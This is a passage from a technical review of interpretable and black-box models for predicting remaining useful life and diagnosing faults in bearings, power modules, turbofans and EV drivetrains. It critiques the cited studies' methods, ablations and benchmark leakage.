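Nothing in the algorithm penalized this. The bagged regressor, which predicts remaining life from the indicators, consists of decision trees. These split the data at thresholds, so they work as well with a falling input as with a rising one. The monotonicity measure is also the same whether an indicator rises or falls.

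In the proceedings version of their paper, Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa instead argue that the algorithm's selection of strong inhibition shows the value of spectral contrast, because it would have selected plain filtering at the fault frequencies if that were better. The result shows that subtracting the surrounding frequencies helped the regressor fit this bearing. But a filter that responds strongly to flat noise is a poor measure of contrast, and general loudness explains the selection at least as well.

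### Four faults that share frequencies

The separate outputs also overlap. The cage indicator uses ten harmonics of the cage frequency, and the eighth is exactly the outer-race frequency, so the indicator always responds to a pit in the outer race. The ball indicator has a similar problem. One of its sidebands lies at 171.6 Hz, less than half a hertz from the inner-race frequency, and a 1.28-second recording is too short to separate the two.

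Tuning made the overlap worse. The cage harmonics are only 13.5 Hz apart, so the wider bells of the tuned filter merge. Between 13 and 135 Hz, the tuned cage indicator subtracts almost everything except bands about 2 Hz wide around the harmonics. It gives the shaft's own rotation at 35 Hz a weight of −0.60, compared with −0.06 for the hand-set values. An unbalanced shaft would therefore change the cage indicator strongly even if the cage were undamaged.

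The paper reports that the cage indicator follows wear from the start of the bearing's life, and does so better after tuning. The indicator may be picking up early wear, or it may be following a slow change in the test rig's general low-frequency vibration. Data from one bearing aren't enough to tell which.

### Tuning on one bearing

The data come from the XJTU-SY dataset, whose 15 bearings ran at three settings: 2,100 turns per minute under 12 kN, 2,250 under 11 kN and 2,400 under 10 kN. Two accelerometers at right angles recorded 1.28 seconds of vibration every minute, at 25,600 readings per second. According to Ksoulos, Bourdalos and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Markov Model-Based Remaining Useful Life Estimation of Rolling Bearings*, the XJTU-SY team stopped each test when the vibration exceeded ten times its normal maximum. Failure in this dataset therefore means exceeding a vibration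 limit, which favors any indicator based on vibration.

Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa computed their indicator for the whole dataset but report results only for the bearing labelled Bearing1_1. It ran at the heaviest load and lasted 2 hours and 3 minutes before its outer race failed. With the hand-set filters, all four indicators jumped at around minute 80, about 40 minutes before the end. The ball indicator had already reacted at around minute 65, which they suggest was due to a milder defect or a precursor of the later one. An early warning would be valuable, but this one came from the indicator for a part that did not fail.

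The tuning used NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that handles several objectives at once. It tries out a population of settings, keeps those that no other setting beats on every objective, and combines and varies them to get the next population. After 155 rounds and 7,750 evaluations it had settled on a set of compromises among three objectives:

- a low squared error of the predicted remaining life,
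- high monotonicity, measured by how well each indicator's ranking matches the order in time,
- smoothness, meaning little jitter from one minute to the next.

The printed formula for the smoothness objective measures the typical size of the jumps between readings, so it grows with jitter, yet according to the text the algorithm maximised it. If the code maximised it too, the search rewarded jittery indicators.

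A bagged regressor trains on random resamples, so the same setting gets a slightly different error each time. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa consider this somewhat useful because it keeps the search from settling on fragile settings. But the setting in the table had the lowest of thousands of noisy errors, and that error is probably low partly by chance.

### Monotonicity against accuracy

Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa found that, among the compromises the algorithm kept, indicators with high monotonicity tended to predict remaining life poorly, although they had expected monotone indicators to predict it better. They describe this tradeoff from plots and don't quantify it.

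They attribute this to the cage indicator, which rises and then falls in a triangular shape over the bearing's life. Suppose an indicator climbs steadily for an hour and then falls for an hour. Its rank correlation with time is about zero, so it fails the monotonicity test. But if a second indicator jumps at the end of the first hour, a model given both can distinguish the climb from the fall and estimate the time quite precisely. They conclude that researchers should judge an indicator by how it develops over time.

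The way they combined the scores may also contribute to the conflict. Monotonicity is the geometric mean of the absolute values of the eight rank correlations, so a single low value can reduce it sharply. If seven correlations are 0.9 and one is 0.01, the mean is 0.51. A good inner-race indicator should stay flat on a bearing whose outer race fails, but this lowers its monotonicity score. The formula therefore favors indicators that respond to damage anywhere, while a diagnosis needs indicators that respond to damage in a specific part.

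An assessor can easily set a limit on an indicator that moves in one direction as a part wears, but the most accurate setting does not have this property. The paper compares the hand-set and tuned indicators by the shape of their curves and does not report the prediction error of the hand-set ones, so it is unclear how much less accurate the readable setting would be.

### What the experiment could not test

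All the reported prediction errors were measured on the data used to train the regressor. The paper's best result came from adding the ten previous readings to the current one, for 88 inputs in total, which made the prediction follow the true remaining life closely. Because 80 of these inputs are the same from one minute to the next, the regressor can do well by matching them to their place in a training sequence. Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa call the work preliminary and say it needs rigorous cross-validation.

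The experiment has no held-out bearing, so it can't show whether the indicator would work on a second one. Even a perfect warning on a single held-out bearing would only put the miss rate below 95%. The experiment also has no black-box baseline, or even a simple one such as overall vibration strength, so it doesn't test the paper's remark that black-box systems often achieve high performance, or any claim that the receptive fields match them.

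The study by Ksoulos and colleagues comes closer to a fair test of a fault-frequency indicator on the same bearing. They trained on two other bearings run under the same load, which lasted 161 and 158 minutes, and then estimated the remaining life of Bearing1_1. Their method, which does include the envelope step, first fits a model to the healthy machine's vibration and removes what the model can predict. It then takes the highest peak near 107.9 Hz in the envelope spectrum and combines it with a measure of the signal's spread. A threshold derived from the first 20 minutes separates healthy from worn, and a statistical model of three successive states (healthy, degrading, critical) estimates the remaining life.

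The estimates were conservative between minutes 10 and 80 because Bearing1_1 changed state earlier than the model predicted. They were closer to the true values in the last 40 minutes. Ksoulos and colleagues call this adequate and give no error figure. Their indicator followed a different path on each of the three bearings, although the bearings were of the same type and ran at the same load and speed.

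Their test also used information that a monitor in a running machine would not have. They chose which high frequencies to filter using a recording from near the end of each bearing's life, including the test bearing's, and they knew in advance that the outer race would fail.

In *When Linear RUL Labels Disagree with Vibration Degradation*, Mousaei Shir-Mohammad, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) tested neural networks on this dataset with a cleaner split, holding out the last bearing at each load. The networks reached an RMSE of 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the target was a wear curve that the researchers had built from the vibration itself, so the error does not translate into minutes. They warn that published errors are easy to misread because studies differ in target, units, failure threshold and choice of test bearings. When the networks trained on two of three runs from another test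 rig and predicted the third, their predictions were on average worse than always guessing the mean. Comparing the training error of the receptive fields with the 0.061 would not show which method is better.

*A Practical Guide to Spectral Fault Receptive Fields* (2026), which covers the method's MATLAB toolbox, makes a more modest case, saying that the indicators "do not replace standard indicators" but organise them into separate channels. It compares the two kinds of indicator on the XJTU-SY data. The toolbox also lets users replace the original sum with other measures, so that a familiar statistic can be applied within the fault-frequency bands. The guide recommends using several channels because sensitivity, smoothness and interpretability trade off against each other. This advice fits the tuning results better than a search for one best setting.

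### Changing speed on the road

Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa designed the filters to shift with the measured shaft speed, but Bearing1_1 ran at a constant speed, so its data can't test this feature. The shift should handle speed changes between recordings, but on the road the speed also changes within a recording. A car at 50 km/h that accelerates at 1 m/s² speeds up by about 9% in 1.28 seconds. An outer-race peak then spreads from 108 to 118 Hz, across the whole wide band, and the filter subtracts most of it as noise.

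Order tracking corrects for changes in shaft speed by resampling the signal at even intervals of shaft angle instead of time. The outer-race fault then appears at 3.08 strikes per turn at any speed.

The strength of the vibration also changes with speed and load, which is harder to correct for. *Robust Fault Diagnosis of Electric Vehicle Drivetrain Using Amplitude Adjustment Techniques* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by Hyundai and the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology, gives an example from real cars. A drivetrain with a weak fault, under gentle acceleration, vibrated less at its bearing frequencies than a healthy one under harder acceleration, so any fixed limit that passed the healthy drivetrain would also have passed the faulty one.

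An earlier method divides the vibration by the square of the speed, because centrifugal force grows that way. Near standstill this means dividing by almost zero, and the result blows up. Oh and colleagues divide instead by a weighted sum of two forces,

$$\alpha = \lambda F_c + (1-\lambda) F_t,$$

where $F_c$ is the centrifugal force and $F_t$ is the force needed to overcome rolling resistance and air drag and to accelerate the car. They fitted the weight $\lambda$ for each sensor axis on recordings from one car with a new drivetrain.

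| Signal | Scatter of vibration strength across driving conditions | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 74.8 | 75.7% |
| Divided by speed squared | 83.1 | 76.3% |
| Divided by the weighted forces | 38.8 | 86.8% |

The correction that used only part of the physics left more scatter than no correction, a practical example of how wrong physics can make results worse. The fuller correction improved the diagnosis by 11 points. An engineer can follow every step, because this correction has one fitted number per axis and the diagnosis only compares overall vibration strength with two limits, 1.2 and 4.0 m/s².

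However, the sample contains only 12 drivetrains from five types of car. Eight were healthy, two had weak faults and two had severe faults, both in the same type of car. If each drivetrain contributed equally, calling all of them healthy would score 67%. Oh and colleagues do not explain how they chose the two limits. If they chose them using the same recordings they tested on, 86.8% is optimistic.

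*Developing Generalized Health Index of Electric Vehicle Drivetrain*, published in the PHM Society's European conference proceedings (PHM Society, 2026), applies the same two corrections and then uses a learned model to compute a single health index. Order tracking needs no extra speed sensor because the speed comes from the car's own data network. The index separated worn vehicles from normal ones across five vehicle types and varying driving conditions.

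This design uses physics to prepare the signal and a learned model to judge the drivetrain's condition. An engineer can check whether the corrected vibration signals from two cars are comparable, but a mechanic can't tell from a single index for the whole drivetrain whether to open the motor or the gearbox. The index also describes only the present condition, so a workshop would still need a separate estimate of how long the drivetrain will last.

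## Experiments that change only the input or one constraint

Muñoz Gutiérrez and Wotawa had no black-box baseline, so their experiment could not show how the physics in their indicator affected performance. Ablations can measure this effect, and those on inverter modules, turbofan engines and bearings show that a physical constraint can make a model more or less accurate. The constraint improved accuracy where it supplied something that the raw signal lacked or hid, and reduced it where it stopped the model from fitting the target freely or where the knowledge behind it did not match the machine under test. An assessor therefore cannot assume a standard loss of accuracy for interpretability.

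### Accumulated stress in inverter modules

Scarpa and colleagues trained the same network with and without physical inputs on two sets of silicon carbide modules that Infineon had cycled to failure. The first set has 60 transistors in modules with soldered chips, which fail by solder fatigue. The second has 24 modules whose chips sit on sintered silver, so they fail by wire lift-off, which makes the voltage jump suddenly. In a companion paper, *Physics-Informed Condition Monitoring of SiC Power Modules*, Scarpa, Kusmenko and colleagues (2026) count at least one such jump in 19 of the 24 modules.

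The network is a neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE). It carries a hidden state $h$, a list of a few dozen numbers, from one load cycle to the next:

$$h_{n+1} = h_n + \Delta t_n\, f(h_n, x_n).$$

Here $x_n$ holds the inputs at cycle $n$, $f$ is a small neural network, and the step $\Delta t_n$ is proportional to the length of the heating pulse. A final layer turns the state into $y$, the fraction of the module's life used so far.

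In the raw version, $x_n$ contains only the on-state voltage and the load current. The physical version adds four running sums:

$$S_T = \sum_{i\le n} T_i, \quad S_{\Delta T} = \sum_{i\le n} \Delta T_i, \quad S_I = \sum_{i\le n} I_i, \quad D = \sum_{i\le n} \frac{1}{N_f(\Delta T_i, t_i)}.$$

$T_i$ is the chip temperature in cycle $i$, $\Delta T_i$ its swing, $I_i$ the current and $t_i$ the heating time. $N_f$ is the number of cycles a module would survive if every cycle were like cycle $i$. For the sintered modules, Scarpa and colleagues fitted

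$$N_f = 532{,}000 \left(\frac{\Delta T}{100}\right)^{-2.94} t^{-0.50}.$$

With 1.5-second pulses, a module should last about 434,000 cycles at a temperature swing of 100 K and 254,000 at 120 K. After 100,000 cycles at 100 K and 50,000 at 120 K, the damage sum $D$ is $0.23 + 0.20 = 0.43$. The formula predicts failure when $D$ reaches 1.

The table gives the mean absolute error as a percentage of the module's life. Every test module was absent from training.

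| Model | Soldered | Sintered |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted power law | 12.1 | 16.9 |
| Convolutional network | 9.9 | 16.0 |
| LSTM | 9.4 | 13.5 |
| Feed-forward network on the last 600 cycles | 4.8 | 15.3 |
| Transformer | 4.6 | 34.3 |
| Neural ODE, electrical signals only | 7.3 | 7.7 |
| Neural ODE, with accumulated stress | 4.1 | 4.9 |

Only the last two rows form an ablation. Adding the sums cut the error by 44% on the soldered modules and 36% on the sintered ones, so using physical inputs did not reduce accuracy here.

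The transformer's sharp loss of accuracy reflects both its input and its method. The model forecasts the voltage until the voltage crosses the 5% limit, and a forecast can't anticipate when a wire will lift off. On the sintered modules, its error exceeded the 25% that a constant prediction of "half used" would give. Scarpa and colleagues did not test it with the accumulated stress as an input.

They also trained every model from scratch on each set of modules. The method worked for both failure mechanisms, but they did not take a network trained on soldered modules and test it on sintered ones. A carmaker would face that case if a supplier changed the packaging after approval.

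An engineer can check the accumulated temperature swing against a thermal model, but the network's roughly 1,300 weights and its hidden state have no physical meaning. Checking the inputs is harder outside the laboratory. Test engineers infer the chip temperature from electrical measurements after calibrating each module, but an inverter in the field has no such calibration. Scarpa and colleagues expect an on-board thermal model to supply the temperature instead. If that model underestimates the temperature swing by 5%, $D$ will grow 14% too slowly.

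The companion paper reports how reliable the network's uncertainty estimates are, which matters directly for a safety case. With electrical inputs alone, the network's 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88.3% of cycles. Adding the sums, with no other change, raised this to 96.6%.

### A monotonicity penalty that changed little

In the companion paper, Scarpa and colleagues also tested a constraint. Wear is irreversible, so a rise in any of the four sums should never lower the estimate of life used. During training they added a penalty

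$$\lambda \cdot \text{mean}\left[\max\left(0,\, -\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_j}\right)^2\right]$$

over the four sums $x_j$, which is zero unless the estimate falls as a sum rises.

The penalty lowered the error from 5.0% to 4.9% for the neural ODE, from 7.3% to 7.2% for a plain feed-forward network, and from 6.8% to 6.3% for a feed-forward network with a short memory. These changes are much smaller than the differences between test splits. The penalty therefore did not noticeably harm accuracy, but it also helped little once the network had inputs that only ever increase. An assessor could not rely on it to rule out wrong-way responses, because it only discourages them during training.

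The 4.9% with the penalty matches the first paper's figure for accumulated stress alone, as do the other measures. The ablation therefore seems to have changed the training as well as the inputs, though the penalty accounts for only about a tenth of a percentage point.

A larger discrepancy is in how the two papers describe the test. The first paper describes holding out all modules from one load setting at a time, so the network is tested on a load it has never seen. According to the companion paper, each of the four splits held out one module from each setting, which leaves five modules in training that ran under the same load as each test module. The reported errors are identical, so one description must be wrong. The second test would be much easier, and its four splits of four modules would cover only 16 of the 24, although the paper says that every module served as a test module once.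 Scarpa and colleagues also fitted the formula for $N_f$ on all 24 modules, which lets a little information about the test modules into the inputs.

### How much of the gain is age

Each module ran through nearly identical cycles until it failed, so every sum grows by almost the same amount per cycle and amounts to a cycle count scaled by the harshness of the test. The improvement from 7.7% to 4.9% may come mostly from giving the network the module's age.

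Neither paper tests an estimate based on age alone. The companion paper's only simple baseline multiplies the relative voltage rise by 20, so that a 5% rise means a fully used life, and has an error of 12.0%. The paper also reports that $D$ at module failure averaged 1.05 with a standard deviation of 0.34, which allows a rough calculation of how accurate an estimate from age alone would be.

If an engineer used $D$ itself as the estimate, the estimate for a module that fails at $D = 1.34$ would be 34% too high throughout, an error of 34 points at the end of life and 17 on average. Over a bell-shaped distribution with the reported spread, the average error comes to about 14%. Knowing the mean life at each of the four load settings could reduce it to about 10%. Age alone therefore does not explain an error as low as 4.9%, and neither does voltage alone. The network does better by combining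 them, but a plain cycle count might have worked as well as the four physical sums. The sums are meant for road use, where harsh and gentle cycles alternate, and should beat a cycle count there, but these constant-load tests could not show that.

Access to age may also explain why the neural ODE still performed well on sintered modules without the sums. Its hidden state runs from the first cycle onward, so it can track age by itself. The other neural networks received only a window of recent cycles, at most 1,800.

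Age is a strong predictor in other test data too. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (Srinivasan, Andresen and colleagues, 2026) compares an age-only model with a convolutional network that uses sensor data. Both are tested on N-CMAPSS, a public dataset of simulated turbofan engines that wear out under recorded flight conditions. The age-only model fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for lifetimes, to the ages at which the training engines failed. For an engine still flying, it discards the part of the curve that the engine has outlived and averages the rest. The errors below are RMSE in flight cycles.

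| Data file | Age only | Sensors only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DS01 | 7.0 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| DS03 | 9.2 | 8.0 | 7.3 |
| DS04, fan faults only | 9.3 | 17.3 | 9.2 |

On two of the three files, a model with no information about the engine's condition outperformed a network that used its sensor data. The ranking is uncertain because each file has only four to six test engines, but a low RUL error on such data is weak evidence that a model detects wear.

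Age stops helping to predict remaining life when machines differ in how long they last. Zhang, Prakash and Tang (2026) show this in *Towards Real-World RUL Prediction for Aircraft Compressors Under Variable Conditions*, which studies compressors that supply cabin air on airliners. They kept the same predictor, an ensemble of decision trees, and changed only its inputs. Two inputs come from the surge margin, the distance between the compressor's operating point and the point where its airflow becomes unstable. Others represent flight hours as sine and cosine waves whose periods reflect the expected lifespan. The two training compressors lasted about 6,900 and 6,300 hours. The table shows the mean absolute error in hours.

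| Life of the test compressor | Surge-margin inputs | Plus age, scale from training units | Plus age, scale estimated for this unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,600 h | 435 | 128 | 245 |
| 9,665 h | 1,342 | 1,530 | 1,222 |
| 11,300 h | 1,730 | 1,952 | 1,149 |

The same age input cut the error by more than two thirds on a compressor with a typical life but raised it by 13% on one that lasted much longer. Estimating each unit's lifespan from the early decline of its surge margin removed most of the added error. In a second test, with each of 18 compressors serving once as the test unit, this estimate lowered the average error from 1,276 to 426 hours. It reduced the error for 16 units and increased it for the other two, whose early decline was hard to make out.

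The first column also includes information about age, because Zhang and colleagues divide both surge-margin inputs by the hours flown. They convert the predicted fraction of life into hours using the test unit's true lifespan, which an airline would not know, so errors in service would be larger.

### A turbofan model made of readable rules

Henry and colleagues left engine age out of their model for this reason. If every engine in a dataset flies to failure, a model that knows the age can score well without reading any wear. Their model is a fuzzy tree, a hierarchy of small sets of if-then rules, for the N-CMAPSS engines. It takes 13 sensor readings per flight, each averaged over the cruise phase, and passes them through four levels:

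1. Ten health leaves each estimate one quantity from three sensors, such as the lost efficiency of the high-pressure compressor.
2. Five component nodes turn these estimates into a damage value between 0 and 1 for the fan, the two compressors and the two turbines.
3. Two shaft nodes combine the damage of the parts on the low-pressure shaft and on the high-pressure shaft.
4. A root node converts the two shaft values into the remaining useful life.

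A typical rule in a leaf sets the compressor's efficiency modifier to −0.00186 when the temperature T30 is high, the pressure P15 is low and the pressure P40 is medium. The rules are fuzzy because a reading can belong partly to two categories. Suppose T30 counts as 80% high and 20% medium, the other two readings fit their categories fully, and the rule for medium T30 gives −0.00086. The leaf then returns the weighted average, $0.8 \times (-0.00186) + 0.2 \times (-0.00086) = -0.00166$. The leaf's output therefore always lies between the lowest and highest values in its rules.

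The component nodes have no learned weights. Henry and colleagues rank the health values of engines undergoing wear in the training data and assign damage values by rank. An engine at the median gets 0.5, one in the worst tenth gets 1, and one in the best tenth gets 0. A component's damage is the higher of its two values. If any component reaches 1, its shaft reaches 1 and the remaining life is 0.

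If an algorithm tuned all four levels of the tree to predict remaining life, the "compressor efficiency" leaf might come to predict failure well but have little to do with the compressor. Tuning had a similar effect on the spectral fault receptive fields. To prevent this in the tree, Henry and colleagues trained it in stages. They fitted the leaves to the simulator's true health values, froze them, fixed the damage map, and tuned only the top two levels for remaining life, which hold 63 of the tree's 333 parameters.

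The tree reached an RMSE of 8.44 cycles on ten test engines in which all five components wear, and 11.51 on 39 test engines with all types of fault. A cap on the RUL lowers both figures by removing the large errors of early life. One preprocessing step also uses the first fifth of each engine's life, whose length is unknown while the engine is flying. Henry and colleagues disclose this but did not measure its effect.

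### The price of a fixed damage map

In their ablation, Henry and colleagues replaced the fixed damage map with one that the algorithm could tune for remaining life. They kept the health leaves frozen, so the experiment measures the effect of only one part of the protection. On engines with several faults, the average RMSE fell from 8.07 to 6.78 cycles, which means the error was about a fifth higher with the fixed map than with the tunable one.

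A second calculation compares the two versions engine by engine on 11 held-out engines. It gives a larger loss of accuracy, averaging 2.14 cycles with a 95% interval from 1.13 to 3.34. The interval excludes zero, even though the two versions' averages overlap within their scatter, because comparing both versions on the same engine removes the noise that comes from some engines being harder to predict than others.

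But pairing alone should not move the average from 1.29 to 2.14. The likely reason is a difference in weighting, which Henry and colleagues do not state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two engines have errors of 4 and 12 cycles with the fixed map and 1 and 11 with the tuned one. The average improvement per engine is 2 cycles, but an RMSE that pools both engines falls only from 8.9 to 7.8, because squaring gives more weight to the engine with the larger error. The paired figure is more useful to an airline that cares about a typical engine, and the pooled figure to one that worries about the largest errors. The paper's conclusion mentions only the smaller figure, 1.29.

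The fixed map is less accurate than the freely tuned version, but later tuning cannot change what its damage values mean. In the freely tuned version, "compressor damage" is whatever number helped to predict failure. The fixed map's values may still be wrong, and it depends on a simulator that supplies the true health of every component. Real engines have no such record, so the leaves would have to be transferred from simulation or trained on workshop findings.

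### Faults the tree can't see

The tree did badly when only the fan wore. When Henry and colleagues held out one data file at a time, the error was 19.6 cycles on the fan file and between 10.2 and 13.2 cycles on the others. The estimated remaining life stayed near its maximum while the engine approached failure, so the errors were late predictions, which are more dangerous than early ones.

They had looked for the cause in advance. For each of the ten health values, they tried all 286 combinations of three sensors. A combination had to follow the true health value (a rank correlation of at least 0.50) and to score at least 0.40 for specificity,

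$$1 - \frac{\text{average reading when the part is healthy and the other shaft is wearing}}{\text{average reading when the part itself is wearing}}.$$

| Health value | Specificity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| High-pressure compressor, efficiency | 0.74 | diagnosable |
| High-pressure compressor, flow | 0.66 | diagnosable |
| Low-pressure turbine, efficiency | 0.54 | diagnosable |
| High-pressure turbine, flow | 0.60 | marginal |
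| High-pressure turbine, efficiency | 0.50 | marginal |
| Low-pressure turbine, flow | 0.42 | marginal |
| Low-pressure compressor, both values | 0.11 to 0.32 | no combination passes |
| Fan, both values | 0.15 to 0.40 | no combination passes |

The verdict also depends on how much the score varied between data splits, so a score of 0.60 can be marginal when 0.54 is not. Even the accepted leaves are less specific than their names suggest. A score of 0.42 means the turbine leaf reads 58% as strongly when the turbine is healthy and only the other shaft is wearing. Henry and colleagues never tested whether the tree can tell apart two parts on the same shaft, so a mechanic could not use it to choose between the high-pressure compressor and the high-pressure turbine.

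They attribute the poor result on the fan to the engine's controller, but have not tested this. The controller holds the fan speed steady by changing the fuel flow, so fan wear shows up as changes in fuel flow and temperature that other faults also cause. The readable structure is probably not the cause, because the convolutional network that Srinivasan and colleagues trained also did worst on the fan file, although its training data included fan faults. Readings from take-off, when the engine works harder, might reveal the wear.

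Henry and colleagues see an advantage in how easy the failure is to recognise, because the damage value rises partway and then stops. A plateau is suspicious in the simulation, where wear always continues until the engine fails. An airline would find a plateau harder to interpret, because a half-worn engine that has stabilised would look the same.

### Properties that a solver could prove

A finite set of rules also allows formal verification, in which a program proves that a property holds for every possible input, where a test checks only some inputs. The tree's output depends on only 13 numbers, and each node combines them through simple polynomials. A solver could therefore search for an input that violates a property and, if none exists, prove it. Henry and colleagues name four candidates:

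- Damage values stay between 0 and 1, and the remaining life stays between 0 and the cap.
- If any component's estimated damage reaches 1, the remaining life is 0.
- More damage never leads to a longer estimated life.
- Some rule applies to every possible reading.

They ran no solver, so none of these properties is proved yet. They expect each to hold by design under stated conditions. Earlier researchers have verified a fuzzy navigation system for drones in a similar way.

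Such proofs would cover less than they seem to, because the second property concerns estimated damage and doesn't cover wear that the leaves miss. A tree that reported a healthy engine throughout every fan failure would satisfy all four properties. Proofs can rule out nonsensical behaviour, such as a remaining life that increases with damage, but the miss rate still has to be measured by tests on failed engines.

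Formal proof does not require a readable model either. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes an annual contest between programs that verify neural networks. In one benchmark, the networks are convolutional and estimate remaining useful life, and the properties to verify include robustness to small input changes and monotonicity. The programs typically calculate limits on the output for a range of inputs. If the limits are too loose to show whether a property holds, they split the range and try again. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns 10.

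Proofs about either kind of model usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. Ladner and colleagues explain that two programs can disagree about an input very close to the limit, so the contest fixes the software version that settles such cases. A developer would have to show that a proof about a wear model covers the code running in the aircraft or car.

The tree's small size should still make proofs easier. Its monotonicity follows from the way Henry and colleagues encode the rules, whereas the penalty in the power-module study only encourages monotonicity. The tree's parts also have names, so a developer can state a property about the high-pressure compressor, for example. For a network without such parts, a developer can only state properties about the sensor inputs and the final output.

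### Moving the signal from time to shaft angle

Physical knowledge can also change the axis of a network's input data, as in order tracking. Nagaswetha and Pathak (2026), in *When Does Domain Adaptation Help on Physical Vibration Sensors?*, used order tracking to test what physics adds to fault diagnosis, a simpler task than predicting remaining life.

The main data come from nine bearings at Paderborn University. Three are healthy, three have outer-race damage and three have inner-race damage. In each of three splits, the networks trained on two bearings of each kind and classified the third of each kind. All training recordings came from a shaft at 25 turns per second. The test recordings had either a lower speed of 15 turns per second, a lower torque or a lower radial force. A pit in the outer race of these bearings causes 3.05 strikes per turn, so its peak in the envelope spectrum moves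 from 76 to 46 Hz at the lower speed. If the spectrum is computed over shaft angle instead of time, the peak stays at 3.05 per turn.

They compared a convolutional network with a Fourier neural operator, which computes directly on the frequency components of its input. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses. Guessing would give 33%.

| What changed | Network | Time axis | Shaft-angle axis |
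|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fourier neural operator | 36% | 61% |
| Torque | Fourier neural operator | 95% | 94% |
| Radial force | Fourier neural operator | 93% | 93% |
| Speed | Convolutional network | 38% | 43% |
| Torque | Convolutional network | 81% | 91% |
| Radial force | Convolutional network | 78% | 78% |

Order tracking helped the operator only when the speed changed, which is when the fault peaks move. For the convolutional network, the gain at the new speed was too small to distinguish from chance.

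The 61% does not show that the type of error changed. On the time axis, the operator classified almost everything as healthy and found only 3% to 4% of the damage. With order tracking, it found 74% of the outer-race recordings and 84% of the inner-race ones, but recognised only 24% of the healthy ones. Order tracking reduced missed faults but increased false alarms, and neither version would be usable.

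Unsupervised alignment removed most of the remaining errors. This extra training step uses recordings from the new speed without diagnoses, and pushes the network to represent them in a statistically similar way to the old ones. With the best alignment method, the operator reached 95% accuracy on the shaft-angle axis. On the time axis it reached 71%, and the result varied widely between runs. A network trained with diagnosed recordings from the new speed reached 97%. For the convolutional network, the same alignment methods combined with order tracking lowered accuracy from 43% to around 30%. Nagaswetha and Pathak tuned the alignment strength on the operator, so a separately tuned convolutional network might lose less accuracy.

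The same correct knowledge was built into the input for both networks, but whether it helped depended on what each network could do with it. This makes it harder to give a general figure for the gain from physical features. The main comparisons also call for caution because their nine runs are three repetitions of only three splits, which provide much less evidence than nine independent tests.

In one control, cutting each recording to exactly 15 shaft turns, without resampling, gave 63%, about the same as order tracking. Cutting the recordings to a fixed 0.6 seconds had no effect. For the operator to work, it is therefore enough that the fault falls on the same frequency component at both speeds.

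Another control tests whether the operator uses the physics of the bearing. A developer would have to show this before an assessor could count that physics in the network's favor. Nagaswetha and Pathak removed a narrow band around 3.05 strikes per turn from the trained operator's input. Recognition of outer-race damage fell from 74% to 33%, while recognition of inner-race damage hardly changed. Removing bands where no fault should appear made almost no difference. Changing the input and measuring the effect gives stronger evidence than a plausible explanation after the fact. The network is still not interpretable, because the test shows that one frequency band matters but not how the network weighs it against the rest.

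The method also depends on knowing the shaft speed. An error that shifted the fault positions by 1% lowered the operator's accuracy from 61% to 51%, and a 2% shift removed the benefit. The study used recordings at constant speed, where a single known value is enough. In an accelerating car, a monitor would have to resample continuously using a speed signal accurate to about 1%.

A second dataset, from Case Western Reserve University, contains damage 0.007, 0.014 and 0.021 inches across. Nagaswetha and Pathak trained networks on two sizes and tested them on the third. No network trained on the 0.007-inch and 0.021-inch damage recognised the 0.014-inch outer-race fault on either axis, even with diagnosed recordings from the same motor load as the test. The recordings themselves may be part of the problem, since an earlier benchmark study found several of the 0.014-inch ones difficult or impossible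 to diagnose with conventional envelope analysis.

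## Comparisons between interpretable and black-box models

Unlike ablations, most published comparisons of interpretable and black-box models change several things at once. The two models differ in inputs, size and often developer, so interpretability is only one possible cause of a difference in error.

In comparisons on batteries, engines and bearings, interpretable models performed anywhere from slightly better to much worse than neural networks. The widest gap was on bearings, where the test was the least fair.

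### How benchmarks distort a comparison

Many tests of bearing models use recordings of the same bearing for both training and testing, a form of leakage that inflates scores. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*, cite a review in which 40 of 41 papers on the Case Western Reserve data used splits that could leak in this way. Another review found that only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 split their data rigorously. When researchers held out whole bearings for testing, accuracy fell from near 100% to between 40% and 60%.

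Part of that fall could come from having fewer bearings to train on, since some were moved out of the training set. Vieira and colleagues therefore trained a model once and tested it twice, on recordings from bearings it had seen and on recordings from new ones. The gap remained, so leakage explains it. Leaky tests probably also overstate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model, since a large network can memorise a bearing's quirks more easily than a threshold with two settings can.

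Capped targets cause a different problem because they lower the error of every model, including useless ones. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026) reports that most papers on deep networks that use C-MAPSS, NASA's older set of simulated turbofan engines, replace every true RUL above 125 cycles with 125. The cap is reasonable because sensors show little wear early in life. The ten engines in file DS01 of the newer N-CMAPSS data lived about 89 cycles on average. A model that ignores the sensors and always returns the best constant would have an RMSE of about 26 cycles on such engines. With RUL capped at 38 cycles, such a model would have an RMSE of about 12 cycles.

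The 38 comes from Cheng and Miao (2026), in *CruiseBench*, who propose a fixed test procedure for N-CMAPSS. They list 15 earlier studies on these data. Eleven do not report whether they capped the RUL, and the caps that others state include 65 and 120 cycles. Some studies use every sensor reading and others one in a thousand. At least one gives its model the simulator's health parameters as inputs, which no real engine can supply. Cheng and Miao conclude that these results should not be ranked against each other. In their own tests, the best network reached an RMSE of 3.46 cycles, with caps between 28 and 43. That figure can't be compared with the fuzzy tree's 8.44 cycles, because the tree had a different target and different test engines.

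Unequal tuning is the hardest of these flaws for a reader to detect. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good settings of its own model, and their measured errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 cycles. The best of the 20 will look about 19 cycles better than average by luck alone. If the team then runs its competitor once with default settings, the comparison overstates its model's advantage by about 19 cycles. The team can prevent this only by choosing settings on a separate validation set that it uses for nothing else.

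### Predicting battery life from the first 100 cycles

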